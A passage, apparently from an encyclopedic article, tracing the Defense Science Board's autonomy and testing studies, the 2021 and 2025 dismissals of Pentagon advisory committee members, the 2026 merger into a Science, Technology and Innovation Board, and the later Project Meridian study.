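In Recommendation 4, the group asked the department's testers to evaluate autonomous systems throughout their working lives. The department usually separated tests during development from tests of whether a system was ready for use. That separation does not suit software that learns, which may behave differently after it has passed. The group proposed repeated rounds of testing and modification, with simulations to cover thousands of situations and field trials to check that the simulations matched reality.

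Eight years later, the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress had ordered, covered the department's testing as a whole. The report again called for continuous testing, this time as part of a strategic shift, according to ExecutiveGov's *Defense Science Board Recommends Strategic Shift in DOD T&E Approach*.

### Trust and catastrophic failure

*Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the 2016 study, objected that the board had not considered catastrophic failures "in any depth". The board had, however, given a chapter to trust and named several possible causes of misunderstanding between a machine and its operator. The machine might reason differently from a person, or fail to detect that conditions had moved outside those it was designed for. Its goal might also differ from the operator's, as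 happened in several airliner accidents in the 1990s, when the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was commanding a climb.

David and Nielsen's group wanted people to be able to see what a machine was doing, predict what it would do next and stop it. The group also wanted the machine to record its reasoning, and warned that an enemy could mistrain a learning system by feeding it misleading experience.

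These are serious precautions, but the federation's criticism had some merit. The chapter mentions "high-regret" outcomes, such as killing friendly troops, without tracing the consequences of any military failure or estimating how likely one might be. It treats trust largely as something people need before they will adopt autonomous systems, although it also warns against trusting them too much. Recommendation 10 was similarly for officials to "anticipate cultural objections" and prepare a communications plan for each program.

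Micah Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, called the study smart and relevant to policy. He also observed that it made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations. The study did not recommend a general policy on such weapons or say when the department should be allowed to use them, but its recommendation 18 did ask the Navy and DARPA to experiment with a minefield of "autonomous lethal" undersea vehicles.

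### Later commissions

The 2016 study had also urged immediate action against adversaries' autonomous systems, and countering them became the subject of a separate study. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that James MacStravic, the acting acquisition chief, commissioned it in May 2017. Michael Griffin, the board's new sponsor, commissioned it again on 18 June 2018. He asked about the threat to US forces, the gaps in their capabilities, and the new weapons and investments they might need.

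Griffin's study was supposed to take a year, but the executive summary of the Defense Science Board's *Counter Autonomy* (2020) is dated September 2020, 27 months after the memo. Armistead (2020), in *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*, quoted from the covering memo by Eric Evans, the board's chair, who had been a member of the 2016 study. Inside Defense reported that the task force found the US military was laying the groundwork for its own autonomous weapons but not preparing enough for its adversaries'. This was the kind of gap Griffin had asked the task force to find, but an executive summary gives outsiders little of the evidence for it.

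Congress could also start a study, as it did with digital engineering, the use of computer models to design and test systems. An act signed on 20 December 2019 directed the board to assess the department's progress in using digital engineering to automate testing. The under secretary for research and engineering still had to issue the terms of reference, and did so only in July 2022. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2022) required the board to give its findings to the congressional defense committees as well as to the under secretary.

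When Congress ordered a study, the under secretary sponsoring it could not choose the main question or keep an unwelcome answer from Congress, but could still affect when the work began and decide how the department would respond. The Defense Science Board's *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* came out in May 2024, almost four and a half years after the act. Acts of Congress led to five of the ten task forces listed in the board's *Current DSB Studies* (2024).

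On 4 October 2023, Heidi Shyu, then under secretary, commissioned a study of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material from prompts. In the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023), she assumed that the department would need the technology, much as Carter had assumed in 2010 that autonomy was valuable. But two of her five questions concerned vulnerabilities, security and unintended harm. The other three were about finding suitable technologies, developing and fielding them faster, and making her own office more efficient.

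Shyu gave the task force no more than 12 months, and its members had no access to the department's computer networks, including email. The study is not on the Defense Science Board's *Current Studies*, a later list that includes work required by the defense act for fiscal 2025. It is unclear whether the task force finished a report, because the board releases some reports only to government readers.

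## Mass dismissals and the merger into a new board, 2021 to 2026

Two Secretaries of Defense, one in 2021 and the other in 2025, dismissed the members of the Defense Science Board and of most other Pentagon advisory committees within three months of taking office. Neither criticized the board's work in his order.

In the last weeks of his first term, Donald Trump used the Pentagon's advisory boards to reward loyalists and push out people he saw as opponents, according to *Bloomberg and others exit DOD advisory boards* (Bertuca, 2025).

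### The 2021 review

On 30 January 2021 Lloyd Austin, the new Secretary of Defense under President Joe Biden, suspended the work of the department's advisory committees. His memo, *DoD Advisory Committees*, also ended most members' service by 16 February. The main exceptions were members whom the President or Congress had appointed.

The officials who sponsored the committees then had to justify keeping them. The under secretary for research and engineering had until 12 March to make a case for both the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. Austin also told sponsors to consider combining committees, so a merger of these two boards was possible five years before it happened.

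Austin wrote that he wanted the committees to serve the department's strategic priorities and their appointments to comply with federal law. An official said that ending all terms at once was "equitable, fair, and uniformly consistent" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Austin Slashes Hundreds of Volunteer Advisory Positions*). The Washington Times (2021) described the order as a way to remove Trump's allies, who might otherwise have served for years on the Defense Science Board and other panels. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2021) wrote to Austin that she strongly supported the suspension.

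Both explanations may be true. The department renewed appointments annually, so Austin could have let unwanted members' terms run out. Dismissing everyone was faster and avoided having to judge each member, but it also removed experienced people. James Gosler, a cybersecurity specialist who worked on more than 30 of the board's studies, was a member from 2010 to 2021, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The board had members again by 2022, when the laboratory's director, Dave Van Wie, joined.

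Austin's memo also required sponsors to consult the Pentagon's White House liaison about candidates for new appointments, which only Austin or the Deputy Secretary could approve. This gave the White House a formal role in choosing the department's technical advisers under Biden, as it would have again under Trump.

### The 2025 dismissals

Several members of the Defense Innovation Board, including its chair, Michael Bloomberg, resigned around the time Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 7 March, Joe Kasper, chief of staff to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, paused the advisory boards' work for a 45-day review (Bertuca, 2025, *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards*).

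Kasper gave sponsors two weeks to submit each committee's membership, costs and current work, and to recommend keeping, closing or merging it. Sponsors also had to explain in one page how the committee's advice had benefited the country and how it fitted the President's goals and priorities such as "restoring the warrior ethos". Austin had asked how committees served the National Defense Strategy, which sets priorities for the whole department, and had not mentioned the President's goals.

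On 23 April 2025 Hegseth ended the service of all members of the committees under review. In the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he said the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell on the Conclusion of Service* also cited the efficient use of resources. Maher's *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (2025) reported that the order covered every committee except those whose members the President or Congress had appointed. Raw Story's *'Bold changes'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the Defense Science Board among the committees covered.

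The clearest sign of outside pressure involved the Defense Policy Board, a different committee. Hegseth removed its members shortly after a Trump supporter attacked it on Tucker Carlson's show, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth Purges Defense Advisory Board After MAGA Came For It* (2025). The scientists on the Defense Science Board may have lost their seats only because the order covered everyone.

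Hegseth asked sponsors to propose new members within 30 days, but the department appears not to have appointed any to the Defense Science Board. The Deputy Secretary could keep members a committee needed for national security reasons. Unless some stayed on that basis, the board had no members for its last nine months.

### The merger

On 29 January 2026 the renamed Department of War announced that it would merge the board with the Defense Innovation Board, which the Pentagon had set up in 2016 to get advice from business leaders. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* lists Eric Schmidt, Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson among its past members. The innovation board held public meetings, and the Pentagon adopted its advice on large-scale cloud computing and, in 2020, its proposed ethics principles for developing,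 testing and using military AI.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted one board of scientists and business leaders that would give clear guidance with less bureaucracy, according to *Pentagon to Form Science, Technology & Innovation Board Through DIB-DSB Merger* (Edwards, 2026). The department criticized an "alphabet-soup era" of overlapping groups that delayed results, in an announcement quoted in *US Department of Defense introduces Science and Technology Innovation Board* (Alvaro, 2026).

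The two boards overlapped, since both advised the same under secretary on technology. It is less clear that having two boards made their advice slow. The under secretary took more than two years, for example, to issue the terms of reference for the digital engineering study. The 2025 dismissals had also just left the Defense Science Board unable to work for most of a year.

The Department of Defense could merge the two boards without an act of Congress because both were "discretionary" committees, meaning the department had chosen to create them. It established the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board on the same basis, through a notice in the Federal Register, so it can close or reorganize this board too.

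### The new charter

The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter*, filed on 25 February 2026, keeps most of the old board's rules. The new board can have up to 40 members, the same limit as in the old board's 2022 charter. Members still serve unpaid terms of one to four years. The board still reports through the under secretary for research and engineering and may not advise on individual procurements.

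Subcommittees still report only to the full board, and their members are not allowed to give officials even progress updates. The board must discuss the subcommittees' findings in public unless the Government in the Sunshine Act allows a closed meeting.

The selection process has also changed little. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* has the under secretary review the shortlist with the White House liaison, as the 2022 plan did. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary may change the membership to suit the work they or the under secretary assign. This can bring in relevant expertise, but it also lets officials change who advises them.

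The new board covers more subjects, with manufacturing, acquisition processes and innovation listed alongside science and technology. It works only on specific tasks assigned in writing by the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the under secretary. In 1960, Engstrom's group had wanted the old board to also choose some problems itself. The new charter reserves no seats for the chairs of other defense advisory committees, who held seven seats on the old board in 2016.

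The board has two permanent subcommittees, each normally limited to 15 members. The Subcommittee on Strategic Options looks for ideas that would help US forces keep their advantage. The Subcommittee on National Security Innovation studies how the department develops new technology and what it could learn from business. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts* lists many subjects for Strategic Options, including space, cyber operations, electronic warfare and undersea equipment. Neither subcommittee's task names autonomy or AI, although the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies" would cover both.

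The department expects to spend $7,077,675 a year on the board. About $6.6 million of this is for contracts and travel, and the rest pays for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The board will expire in February 2028 unless the department renews it.

### Members

The department appointed the members in two rounds. The first 18 included Gosler and the chair, Milan Nikolich, both of whom kept their jobs at the Applied Physics Laboratory. Nikolich was the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering for research and technology from 2018 to 2020, during Trump's first term. Gosler had spent more than 30 years at Sandia National Laboratories, working on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons, and served on one of the old board's permanent subcommittees from 2023 to 2025.

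As with the 2016 autonomy study, which had six members from the laboratory, the board's recommendations could bring work to their employer.

On 27 May 2026 the Department of War announced a second round of 15 members, bringing the total to 33, and praised the new members' "disruptive mindset". The department's list omits some members' degrees and military ranks, but it shows PhDs for 12 of the first 18 members and three of the 15 added in May. The second group includes Christopher Miller, Trump's former acting Secretary of Defense, David Norquist, his former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Kelvin Droegemeier, his former science adviser. The list gives retired military ranks for eight of the 33 members, none of them a general or admiral. Retired generals and admirals held six seats on the old board in 2016.

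### The first studies

Congress required the new board's first two studies. One concerns Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, where the US Army has a garrison and the Ronald Reagan missile test site. The board must advise whether both should join the Major Range and Test Facility Base, the department's group of core test ranges. It must also examine why the site's funding is split and how the garrison's condition affects testing. The requirement comes from the defense act for fiscal 2025, which Congress passed more than a year before the merger, so the new board inherited the work.

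The other study, required by the defense act for fiscal 2026, is about how the Secretary's office should organize software development and delivery for the whole department. Like the Kwajalein study, it largely concerns management.

The new board scheduled a closed meeting about Kwajalein for 12 to 14 May in Huntsville, Alabama. According to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), all three days were closed because classified and unclassified material were too "intertwined" to separate, the same wording as in 2018. PolicyRisk's *Secret DoD Board Plots Missile Tests on Pacific Atoll* lists another closed meeting for 23 to 25 June. A second Department of Defense notice (2026) scheduled a third for 14 to 16 July in Arlington, Virginia, to end with a vote on the finished study.

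Secrecy about a missile test site is understandable, but the study also covers funding and garrison upkeep, and it is hard to see why the board could not discuss at least some of those topics in public.

### Criticism of the new board

Before these meetings, Defense One asked a Pentagon spokesperson whether the new board would meet in public, as the innovation board had, and got no response. Before the second round of appointments, a former senior defense official told Defense One that the members were all white and mostly male, which the official thought would damage the board's credibility with the public. The membership plan defines balance by background, experience and thought, and the department entered "N/A" under other factors.

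Defense One's most serious criticism concerned AI ethics. The department's January 2026 AI strategy did not mention the principles the department had adopted in 2020, and it required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Defense One concluded that the Pentagon was playing down the ethical use of AI, "if not abandoning" it. The omission does not repeal the principles, and the merger did not cause it. But the innovation board, which had proposed the principles, no longer exists to ask about their status.

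Another former official, who had worked on military AI, was more worried about how the department tests AI software than about written policy, because good testing would keep bad software out of use regardless of the policy. In May 2025, the Pentagon had cut the office that oversees the services' testing by about half. The official did not think the cut was a problem in itself, because the services do the initial testing. The Defense Science Board had called in 2016 and 2024 for continuous testing, which would be harder to oversee with fewer people.

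### Project Meridian

The department's next major study of autonomy appears to have bypassed the new board. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of the technology that US forces will need in future wars. Its co-directors are Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defense company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Hegseth's memo lists AI, autonomy and robotics among the fields that will change warfare (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). The findings are due within 120 days, by 28 January 2027, as a public report with a classified annex. The 2016 autonomy study took about 19 months from commission to final memo.

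Michael will commission the work through a partner organization, which the memo does not name. Eight months earlier, he had presented the merger as a way to get advice from a single board. The new board was already in place, with Michael as its sponsor, and its charter covered the subject.

SpaceX and Anduril both have large Pentagon contracts (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported concern that the companies could benefit from the study's recommendations. The Defense Science Board faced the same objection for decades, but its members were subject to federal ethics rules, and the department sometimes kept people off a study because of their employers. It is unclear whether Meridian's co-directors must disclose their finances or stay out of subjects that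 affect their companies.
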